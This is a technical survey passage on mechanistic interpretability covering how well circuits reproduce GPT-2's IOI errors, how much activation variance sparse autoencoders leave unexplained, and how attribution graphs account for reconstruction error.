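The procedure for IOI (discard the repeated name and output the other) never gives a wrong answer on these prompts, but GPT-2 small sometimes does. An explanation of what the model computes should cover those errors too. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits reproduce them. The model chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 new IOI prompts. They ran the manual circuit of 26 heads and three automatically discovered circuits, and counted how often each gave the same answer as the model, separately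 for the model's correct answers and its errors. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) also scores circuits on agreement with the model's own answers to unseen prompts.

Under mean ablation, the four circuits matched 97.3–99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. The table also includes results for resample ablation, which replaces each activation with one from a single altered prompt instead of an average. Faithfulness is scaled so that the empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1.

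| IOI circuit | Size | Faithfulness, mean ablation | Faithfulness, resample | Errors matched, mean ablation | Errors matched, resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 15.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG, a variant of EAP | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 41.7% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 11.4% | 17.6% |

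There are only two candidate names, so when a circuit failed to reproduce one of the model's errors, it gave the correct name. A faithfulness above 1 means that the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the model does. The model errs on fewer than 1% of prompts, so under mean ablation the manual circuit still agrees with it on almost 99% of all prompts, and an average over all prompts almost entirely hides the circuit's failure to match the errors.

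The results depend greatly on the choice of ablation. Switching from mean to resample ablation lowered the manual circuit's faithfulness from 0.956 to 0.644. The circuit matched more of the model's errors but fewer of its correct answers (91.2%). Zhang and colleagues also tried optimal ablation, which replaces each missing part with a constant trained to keep the circuit's output close to the model's. With this method, the manual circuit matched only 10.0% of the model's errors.

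All three automated methods were designed to match the model's full output distribution, including its wrong answers, so the choice of goal does not seem to explain why they missed so many errors. They may have had too few errors to learn from. In a separate ACDC experiment that gave errors half the total weight, the share of errors matched rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but the share of correct answers matched fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

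The model's preference may also be weak when it makes an error, so that any small disturbance could reverse its answer. To check, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer on which the model's preference was about equally strong. On IOI, this made little difference to the results for the manual circuit, which matched 94.9% of the paired correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. A gap between correct answers and errors remained for every IOI circuit under every kind of ablation.

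Results on other tasks were more mixed. In the docstring task, a small attention-only model predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function, and it is wrong on about 35% of prompts. Under mean ablation, the EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4% of those errors and 65.6% of the correct answers, and pairing by strength of preference widened that difference. Under optimal ablation, the same circuit matched errors much less often than correct answers. For the manual docstring circuit, the gap between correct answers and errors fell from 41.3 percentage points under mean ablation to 8.2 under resample ablation, mainly because the circuit matched far fewer correct answers.

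Zhang and colleagues also tested larger models on subtraction and on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Errors were common in some of these tests. They made up 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit for Google's Gemma 2 on the harder ARC questions, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of correct answers and only 54.4% of errors. Close calls explained more of the gap in these tests. For Llama 3.1 with 2% of the edges, agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% when the researchers counted only correct answers paired with errors. Agreement on errors was higher, at 54.9%. For Gemma 2 on the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained after pairing at several circuit sizes. Pairing left only 20 subtraction errors, too few to conclude much from.

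### Finding the missing parts

Zhang and colleagues then searched for what the manual IOI circuit lacked. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head at a particular position in the prompt, and selected 63. They tested the extended circuit on 26,000 held-out prompts, 225 of which the full model answered incorrectly. The extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2% for the manual circuit, but agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. That is 137 more errors reproduced and 106 fewer correct answers.

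Random extensions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, so adding more heads was not enough by itself. A general tilt towards the subject's name was not enough either, reproducing 20.4% with the same loss of correct answers. The improvement was smaller under resample ablation, from 40.9% to 60.9%. On a further 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the half-point limit the researchers had set.

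Zhang and colleagues traced how the additions caused the 137 recovered errors. One influence was the object being given, which the simple procedure ignores. Given the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the extended circuit picks Courtney instead of Sara. The researchers replaced the information the added heads had taken from the object's position with what they would have taken if the object had been "snack". This restored the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they also held the output of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore seems to affect how well these heads suppress the subject's name, though the researchers do not know which property of the object matters.

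Another influence came from five heads in the first layer, which help change how the model represents the correct name. The name movers then retrieve it less strongly, while the negative name movers retrieve it more strongly. Transferring only this change to the original circuit reproduced 35 of the errors.

These experiments give good evidence that the manual circuit omitted parts that affect the model's answers. Even the extended circuit fails to match about a quarter of the errors. Zhang and colleagues regard reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit, as one of their results illustrates. For a small Qwen model on the harder ARC questions, they added a fixed correction to the score of each answer letter. The share of errors that the circuit matched rose from 38.5% to 62.8%, and agreement on correct answers also improved, even though they had added no missing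 parts to the circuit.

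## How much of a model's activations dictionaries leave unexplained

Attention heads are parts of the model itself, so researchers can read the output of each head in a circuit exactly. But a circuit made of latents inherits the SAE's error e, the difference between the real activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. The size of this error depends on the measure used, and researchers still disagree about whether larger dictionaries would remove it.

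### Scoring a reconstruction

The most common score is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

h̄ is the average activation, and E is an average over many tokens. A perfect SAE scores 0, replacing every activation with h̄ scores 1, and a bad enough SAE can score more than 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 100 from their mean and the average squared error is 20, the FVU is 0.2, and researchers say the SAE explains 80% of the variance. Some papers divide by the squared length of the activation instead, which makes an SAE look better when the activations share a large common component, because the SAE can easily reproduce that component.

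An FVU means little unless we know how many latents can be active at once. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest coefficients for each activation and set the rest to zero. Reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the dimension of the activation, so dictionaries of different sizes can only be compared fairly at the same k.

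Raising k usually lowers the error, but it doesn't always help an SAE find the right features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active latents and 23.4% with 50.

The other common score is the one behind the 79% that Bricken and colleagues reported for their small model. It uses the model's loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better:

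loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_model)

where L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_SAE the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_ablated the loss when the activation is ablated. The result depends heavily on what ablation means. In the table below, all the losses are invented. The intact model has a loss of 3, setting the activation to zero gives a loss of 12, and setting it to its average gives a loss of 6.

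| Replacement for the activation | Loss | Recovered, zero ablation | Recovered, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good SAE's reconstruction | 3.3 | 97% | 90% |
| A poor SAE's reconstruction | 4.5 | 83% | 50% |
| The same average vector every time | 6.0 | 67% | 0% |

The average vector contains no information about the prompt, yet it recovers two thirds of the loss if the baseline is zero. The percentage recovered also depends on which activations are set to zero. Bricken and colleagues set one MLP's output to zero, which leaves the rest of the residual stream intact. Setting the whole residual stream to zero removes everything that earlier layers have computed, and this raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction looks good. The 79% for an MLP is therefore not comparable with a percentage for the residual stream.

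### Loss expressed as training compute

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the network. It recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to a zero-ablation baseline. They considered this figure misleading and proposed instead comparing the model running on the SAE's reconstructions with a model that received less training.

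A model's average loss falls fairly predictably as developers spend more compute on training it, so researchers can insert an SAE, measure the loss, and estimate how much compute would train an ordinary model to the same loss. With the 16-million-latent SAE inserted, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The same SAE can recover 98% of a model's loss and still leave the model only as good as one trained with 10% of the compute. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, zero ablation raises it to 12, and a model trained with a tenth of the compute has a loss of 2.2. An SAE that raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.2 has recovered (12 − 2.2)/(12 − 2), or 98%, but the loss now matches that of the model trained with a tenth of the compute.

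The compute-equivalent score is easier to interpret than loss recovered but harder to obtain, because it requires a curve of loss against training compute that outsiders often lack. It also averages over tokens, so it does not show which abilities the SAE failed to preserve. A smaller model and a large model with an SAE inserted might have the same loss but fail on different prompts.

### Scaling curves and their constant

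Larger dictionaries leave less unexplained. Gao and colleagues found that, for a fixed k, the error follows a power law in the number of latents n plus a constant:

L(n) = A · n^(−α) + B

L is the squared error divided by the error from always predicting the mean, so it is an FVU. As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and B remains. Both terms depend on k. In the published coefficients for GPT-4, raising k from 32 to 128 increases α from about 0.16 to 0.22, so extra latents help more when more of them can be active. It also lowers B from about 0.20 to 0.18. If the formula held for arbitrarily large n, no dictionary with 32 active latents would explain more than about 80% of the variance at that layer.

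The error also depends on the model's size. With k fixed at 32, dictionaries for larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted the same kind of curve to public SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, choosing those with about 60 active latents. Engels and colleagues obtained

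FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 · W^(−0.317)

where W is the number of latents in the dictionary, not the dimension of the activations. The second term halves each time the dictionary becomes about nine times larger. The next table compares this curve with a power law that has no constant and passes through the same values at the two smallest sizes.

| Latents | Fitted curve | Power law without a constant |
|---|---|---|
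| 2¹⁴ (16,384) | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| 2¹⁷ (131,072) | 0.251 | 0.251 |
| 2²⁰ (about 1 million) | 0.219 | 0.202 |
| 2³⁰ (about 1 billion) | 0.190 | 0.098 |

At a million latents, the largest size in the collection, the two curves are still close. At a billion latents, the curve with the constant predicts almost twice the error of the curve without it. The constant improves the fit over the sizes that people have trained, and Gao and colleagues likewise found that their fits were substantially worse without one. But the floor of 0.186 assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data, and nobody has measured an SAE at that floor.

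The constant B describes dictionaries of practical size, trained in a particular way, and is not a mathematical limit on all dictionaries. A large enough dictionary could contain an entry close to every possible activation, so a single active latent could reconstruct any of them almost perfectly. Such a dictionary would be useless, because it would amount to a list of activations, but its possibility is why Gao and colleagues at first expected no constant. Language models have an irreducible loss because text is partly unpredictable, whereas an SAE receives the same activation that it has to reproduce.

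To see what might cause the constant, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on pure Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions, about as many as the activations of GPT-2 small have. The error fell as n^(−0.04) on the noise, compared with roughly n^(−0.26) on the real activations. At those rates, halving the error takes a dictionary about 14 times larger for GPT-2 small and about 33 million times larger for noise. If part of an activation has as little structure as this noise, its contribution to the error would look constant over any feasible range of dictionary sizes, even though it was still falling. The experiment shows that unstructured components could produce the bend in the curve, but not that GPT-4's activations contain any. They suggest a spectrum of components with more or less structure, and say they do not fully understand the constant.

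Estimates for other layers are weaker still. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 844 public SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Most layers have SAEs of only two dictionary sizes, which is too few to estimate a constant, because a power law can fit two points after subtracting any constant smaller than both. The paper therefore assumed that the constant, B, was zero when comparing all the layers, and fitted it only at the few layers with at least three sizes. It found that the rate of improvement varies with depth, so a curve from one layer of GPT-4 or Gemma cannot represent a whole model.

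### How much of the error is predictable

Engels and colleagues found that much of the error can be predicted from the activation, which would be impossible if the error were random noise. They used this to divide the error into two parts.

They recorded about 247,000 activations on 300 passages of text, skipping the first 200 tokens of each because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. They fitted a matrix b on 150,000 of these activations to predict the error e from the activation h, and tested it on the rest. The prediction b·h is the linear error, and the remainder, e − b·h, is the nonlinear error.

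A dictionary that lacks a latent for some feature can produce linear error. If the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, the error contains exactly the part of h that lies along this direction, which a matrix can extract. Interference between overlapping features produces nonlinear error, because the ReLU sets some coefficients to zero depending on which features are active together, and no single matrix can reproduce that.

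The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE. It predicted less for larger dictionaries and for those with more active latents. Shrinkage alone does not explain the linear error. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the real activations, but if shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted error would have pointed in nearly the same direction as h, and the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

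The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. In their summary of results, Engels and colleagues report that a single weighted sum of the numbers in h accounted for 70–95% of the variance in the squared length of e, although they also describe lower values in the first few layers and a steep drop in the last few. High values would be expected if the error consisted of many nearly perpendicular features. For example, if two perpendicular features have strengths 3 and 2 whenever they are active, the squared length is 9 when only the first is active, 4 when only the second is, and 13 when both are. A weighted sum that multiplies the first feature's strength by 3 and the second's by 2 gives the same three values.

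The paper's abstract summarises these results as "about half" of the error vector and over 90% of its norm. Neither figure is constant across models, or even within Gemma. For layer 20, the fitted curves imply the following division, with each number given as a fraction of the activations' variance.

| Latents | Total FVU | Part that shrinks with size | Linear error that persists | Nonlinear error |
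|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁴ | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 2¹⁷ | 0.251 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 2²⁰ | 0.219 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 |

As the dictionary grows, the linear share of the error, which includes the part that shrinks, falls from 61% to 44%. "About half" is therefore reasonable for this layer over this range, but it would be wrong to apply it to a much larger dictionary. The nonlinear error stayed at about 0.122 across the range, and Engels and colleagues assume it would stay there as dictionaries grew further. It was also roughly constant at a middle layer of the smaller Gemma model. At the four other layers they examined, it fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, though too few SAEs exist there to be confident.

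Engels and colleagues also compared dictionaries of different sizes token by token. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by one fixed number predicted a larger SAE's error on the same token well, and the prediction worsened only gradually as the difference in size grew. This could help researchers forecast the benefit of a larger dictionary before training it. But it is discouraging for completeness, because larger SAEs mostly have their largest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones, instead of leaving a small error spread evenly across the text.

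### What the error may consist of

Engels and colleagues propose that an SAE's error is the sum of three things: features that the dictionary has not learned, dense structure that no short list of directions can represent, and mistakes that the SAE makes in reconstructing the features it has learned. Adding latents to the dictionary should reduce the first, but the other two may require a different method.

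Unlearned features are the most easily understood possible source of the error. A dictionary of limited size tends to learn common features before rare ones, and the part of the error that shrinks as dictionaries grow presumably comes from features that only larger ones include.

Dense structure could be noise, as in the Gaussian experiment, but it could also be information that the model uses on most inputs. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that latents active very often, which researchers had suspected were training artefacts, frequently reflect meaningful representations. If so, a method that rewards sparsity is poorly suited to part of what the model represents. Curved arrangements of activations would cause a related problem, because a few straight directions can only approximate them. On 150 artificial datasets, Zaher and colleagues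 found that how quickly dictionaries improved as they grew depended on the number of dimensions in the data, while the error left at the largest size they trained depended on curvature.

Reconstruction mistakes include shrinkage and the misread coefficients that interference causes. Engels and colleagues suspect that such mistakes make up most of the nonlinear error, and that the linear error is mainly unlearned features and dense structure. To test this, they treated the SAE's own reconstructions as if they were real activations, because reconstructions are sums of known latents. They hid some of the latents, added noise to the input to imitate dense structure, and added noise to the output to imitate reconstruction mistakes. Their estimates of the two kinds of noise had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts they had added, and only 0.14 and 0.10 with the amounts of the other kind.

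This is encouraging, but the method failed when Engels and colleagues built artificial activations from random directions instead of an SAE's latents. It indicated nonlinear error even when they had added no noise. They suggest that random vectors are a poor imitation of a language model, and other researchers have had similar trouble with them. Engels and colleagues measured how much of the error is linear and how much is nonlinear, but their division of the error by cause is still a hypothesis that works on one kind of artificial data.

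Some results on the real model fit the hypothesis. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from a dictionary with 16,000 latents. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left an FVU of about 0.59, compared with 0.54 for linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. These differences are small, however, and one might expect a wider gap if nonlinear error contained no features at all.

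They also tried to remove the nonlinear error. They kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the SAE's one-step calculation of the coefficients with a search algorithm that adds latents one at a time to improve the fit. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed, so it does not come mainly from a weak encoder. Using the reconstructions of earlier parts of the network worked somewhat better but explained at most about 10% of the total error.

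Researchers cannot safely discard the nonlinear error as noise, whatever its cause. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

### Why variance is a poor guide to behaviour

That proportionality held on average at one layer. In other cases, a small error in variance leaves out a great deal, because a few directions can dominate the variance. In many transformers, a few numbers in the residual stream become enormous at particular tokens. Early MLPs produce these massive activations, which cause later attention heads to attend to those tokens when no others are more useful. The massive activations can be almost the same whatever the text is about.

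Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models and calculated FVU separately for the single direction with the most variance, known as the first principal component, and for everything else. They call the variance outside that direction content variance. If w is the share of variance along the dominant direction, then

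FVU_total = w · FVU_dominant + (1 − w) · FVU_content

In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 99.9%. The SAEs reproduced the dominant direction almost exactly but left 33.0% of the content variance unexplained. Because content was only about 0.11% of the total variance, this error added only 0.0004 to the overall FVU, and the SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance overall. The overall score understated the content error by a factor of about 890.

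The problem affects some published SAEs much more than others. For the original Gemma Scope collection, which Engels and colleagues used, Delisle and Tan found that the typical content FVU was only a few percent higher than the total, so the curves for layer 20 are probably sound in this respect. It was about twice the total for Gemma Scope 2, a later release, and nearly 100 times the total for a collection of Qwen SAEs. The Qwen ratio dropped to about 1.03 after Delisle and Tan removed activations with extreme lengths (fewer than 1% of them), as the SAEs' developers had done in training. Rescaling each activation before training has a similar effect. For one GPT-2 dictionary, the ratio is 10.9 on the original activations and 1.03 on the rescaled ones.

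To remedy this, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This reduced content error by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but more than a fifth of the content variance remained unexplained. In the other models, it reduced content error by less than 5%. Across the affected models, inserting the new SAEs degraded predictions by up to 44% less than inserting standard SAEs with the same number of active latents.

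The dominant direction still affects the model's predictions, even though it carries little information about the text. Gao and colleagues found this at the first token of each passage in GPT-2 small, where the residual stream vector is usually more than ten times longer than at other tokens. Their SAEs reconstructed that token with an unusually low normalised error, yet replacing it with the reconstruction harmed predictions more than replacing other tokens did. A small percentage error in such a long vector can be a large change, and later tokens may depend on that vector through attention. Normalised error also fell near the network's output, while the harm to predictions grew.

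Conversely, a large error can do little harm if it lies in directions that barely affect later layers. Zaher and colleagues point out that some small changes to an activation have no effect on the output, but an SAE's training penalises errors in those directions as much as errors in any other direction. Gao and colleagues saw a milder version of this in GPT-2 small, where TopK SAEs damaged predictions less than other types of SAE with the same squared error.

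How harmful an SAE error seems also depends on the comparison. Engels and colleagues cite Wes Gurnee's finding that SAE errors damage predictions more than random changes of the same length. Later studies found that this difference disappeared when the random change pointed from one real activation towards another. SAE errors therefore lie in directions to which the model is more sensitive than it is to arbitrary noise, but they are not uniquely harmful.

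For experiments on a single latent, researchers can avoid the error instead of reducing it. If they change the coefficients from z to z′ and insert the new reconstruction, they also delete e, and the measured effect mixes the two changes. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the alternative, which is to keep the error in place:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

When z′ = z, the model runs exactly as before, however bad the dictionary is. So the effect of an edit depends only on the latents the researcher changed, although the model might never produce the edited activation by itself. Researchers can therefore test claims about particular latents while a fifth of the variance remains unexplained. But the unexplained part still influences the output, so anyone tracing a whole computation has to account for it, usually by giving it its own nodes.

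## The unexplained share of traced circuits

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method for tracing how a language model computes its output on a single prompt. It produces an attribution graph with separate nodes for reconstruction error, so researchers can follow the parts of a computation they can interpret and estimate how much of it passes through parts they can't. The error nodes follow an approach that *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) credits to Marks and colleagues.

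### Building an attribution graph

One of the examples in *Circuit Tracing* is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer research model completes with "DAG". To trace how it does this, Ameisen and colleagues first trained a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If z(l) stands for the latents' activations at layer l, the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output f(l) is

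f̂(l) = D(1→l) z(1) + D(2→l) z(2) + … + D(l→l) z(l)

where each D is a matrix found in training. Replacing every MLP with its reconstruction gives a replacement model. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, of which about 88 were active per token. With this dictionary, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. These were all prompts that the original completed correctly, but with less than 80% confidence. Part of the difficulty is that an error in one layer changes the input to the next, so errors accumulate.

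For a particular prompt, researchers can prevent this by building a local replacement model. They run the original model once, record its activations, and then make three changes to the replacement model:

- they freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each head takes from each earlier token, at their recorded values;
- they freeze the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream;
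- at every layer and token, they add the error e(l) = f(l) − f̂(l) as a constant.

Each latent's input is now a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, which can be input tokens, other latents or error nodes. Each contribution becomes an edge in the graph. An earlier latent's contribution is again its activation multiplied by a weight, but this weight holds only for this prompt. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph shows where an unexplained contribution goes but not where it came from.

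Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune the graph, keeping the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output and then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence left in the graph. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. Finally, people group latents that play similar roles and label the groups.

In the acronym graph, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through latents for their first letters to latents that promote "DAG". To check this in the original model, the researchers reversed the sign of each set of latents' activations. Suppressing the latents for a word also suppressed the latents for its first letter, as expected from the graph.

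### Why an exact match proves little

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on the prompt it was built for. The first MLP receives the same input in both models, and adding the error to the dictionary's reconstruction restores the MLP's original output, however inaccurate the reconstruction is. The next layer therefore receives the same residual stream. Its attention patterns and scaling factors are copied from the original model, so the same reasoning applies to it and to every later layer.

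If every latent were zero, the error nodes would hold every MLP's entire output. The match would still be exact, but the graph would explain nothing about the MLPs.

The two models can also respond differently to the same change in an activation. Ameisen and colleagues measured this by making identical changes to both. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, but they did not make the responses more alike, and the largest showed signs of doing slightly worse.

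Predictions about pairs of latents were more accurate. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier latent. This test is somewhat easy to pass, because the experiments froze attention and fixed the MLP outputs over a few layers, which nearly guarantees that some direct effects match the predictions.

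### Scoring the paths

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to estimate how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both first divide the absolute value of each edge by the total for all edges entering the same node, so that each node's inputs sum to 1.

The graph completeness score considers one step at a time. For each node, it takes the share of the input that does not come from error nodes, and then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. It is unrelated to the completeness tests for circuits described earlier. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt. In the notation of Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, if A is the matrix of normalised edges, then

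B = A + A² + A³ + …

adds up the influence of paths of every length, and the replacement score is the sum of B's entries from the input tokens to the output.

An invented graph with a single chain of latents shows how the scores differ.

| Node | Incoming edges | Share not from errors | Influence on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3 from latent B, −1 from an error node | 0.75 | 1 |
| Latent B | 4 from latent A, 1 from an error node | 0.80 | 0.75 |
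| Latent A | 9 from an input token, 1 from an error node | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The replacement score is 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.90, or 0.54. The completeness score is about 0.80, the average of 0.75, 0.80 and 0.90 weighted by the last column. Every node gets most of its input from explained sources, but almost half of the influence on the output starts at an error node.

Ameisen and colleagues compared their dictionary with per-layer transcoders, in which each latent writes only to its own layer's MLP output. Both had 10 million latents. The fourth column of the next table is a rough calculation that does not come from the paper. It assumes that the chance of avoiding an error node is the same at every step of a path and equals the completeness score.

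| Dictionary | Completeness score | Average path length | Completeness to the power of path length | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 2.3 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The estimates are close to the actual scores, but this may be partly luck. The paper lists the scores beside example graphs for one prompt and the path lengths beside graphs for another, and real paths vary in length and in how much error they contain. Still, the arithmetic suggests why a small omission at each step becomes a large one over a whole path, and that most of the improvement came from shorter paths, since a completeness score of 0.78 and a path length of 2.3 would already give an estimate of about 0.56.

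The value of shorter paths depends on what they leave out. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of latents for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer graph merged into latents at layer 1. If the later layers only amplify a signal, this merging makes the graph easier to read and loses little. But the per-layer graph also showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show. If the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph scores higher partly because it skips steps that the model takes.

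Pruning adds to the unexplained part. When Ameisen and colleagues counted pruned nodes as errors, a 236-node graph for another acronym had a completeness score of 0.87. At the default setting, the graph had 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

### Graphs for open models

Other researchers can now make these graphs for models with public weights. *circuit-tracer*, a library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), supports several model families, including versions of Google's Gemma 3 with up to 27 billion parameters. It uses the same pruning thresholds by default and limits each graph to 7,500 latents. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies the same limit, on the grounds that the remaining latents are unlikely to matter and that larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

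*CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Zhuo and colleagues obtained 0.62 and 0.90 for the larger Qwen3-8B, averaged over 100 prompts. They used only prompts that the model completed correctly, so these scores don't measure how well the graphs account for its mistakes.

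*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph built from all of the model's own MLP neurons has a perfect replacement score of 1.0, because nothing has been replaced and so there is no reconstruction error. This score is not very informative, since many of the neurons are polysemantic. With only 10 to 100 active units, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. *ADAG* (2026) also traces circuits through neurons, then groups them and describes the groups automatically. This avoids error nodes, but the unexplained part may then be in the descriptions.

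### What frozen attention leaves out

Neither score counts the computation that determines where attention goes. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the output, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns.

Other graphs miss the central step. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that attention goes there because "Aunt" came before it, which is the defining step of an induction circuit. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945 but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In a separate investigation, the researchers found three latents that respond to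 correct answers, and interventions showed that these were crucial.

Attention is harder to trace because an attention score depends on two tokens at once. Before normalisation, a head's score for tokens i and j has the form hᵢᵀMhⱼ, where M is a matrix belonging to the head. Writing each h as a reconstruction plus an error gives

hᵢᵀMhⱼ = ĥᵢᵀMĥⱼ + ĥᵢᵀMeⱼ + eᵢᵀMĥⱼ + eᵢᵀMeⱼ

Three of the four terms contain an error. Even the fully explained term is a sum over pairs of latents, so 100 active latents at each token would give 10,000 pairs for a single head.

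*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced a method that explains attention patterns by interactions between features and adds these interactions to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides attention scores among the features it identifies and measures how much of each score they leave unexplained. Both methods explain part of the attention computation, but replacement scores from graphs with frozen attention still exclude it.

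### Which latents enter the graph

Standard graphs also contain only latents that are active on the prompt, so they omit suppressed ones. This limited Ameisen and colleagues when they studied how Claude decides whether it can answer a question, because latents for familiar names suppress others that promote declining to answer. The researchers found the suppressed latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

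Small changes can also alter which latents are active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied this in TopK SAEs on consecutive layers of small models. Suppose an SAE keeps the two highest scores, and three latents score 5, 3 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the second latent's score to 2.8, its coefficient falls from 3 to 0, and the third latent's coefficient rises from 0 to 2.9. A standard graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts only that the second latent's coefficient falls from 3 to 2.8.

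In five public pairs of SAEs, setting one latent to zero changed which latents were selected in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, latents entering or leaving the selection accounted for an average of 73–84% of the squared change in the coefficients. Li proposed a margin graph, which applies the predicted changes to all the scores and then selects latents again. For one pair, this reduced the median error in the predicted coefficient changes from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

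But when Li used those coefficients to predict the model's output on subject-verb agreement, the margin graph did worse than the standard one. When converted back into activations, the latents that switched on or off produced a larger change than the model itself makes. So, at least on this task, the margin graph described the dictionary more accurately but the model less accurately. This may not hold for other kinds of dictionary. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, where coefficients change gradually, latents switching on or off accounted for only 5% of the squared change.

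### A quarter of the prompts

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a dictionary of 30 million latents. They judged that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but said this share was hard to quantify precisely. They made this estimate before Kamath and colleagues added attention to the graphs. They also stressed that the cases they published were successes, and that even these captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

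A partial graph can still support a specific claim. Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph includes latents for Texas as an intermediate step. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas latents and activated latents for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used a representation of the state, even though much of the graph remained unexplained.

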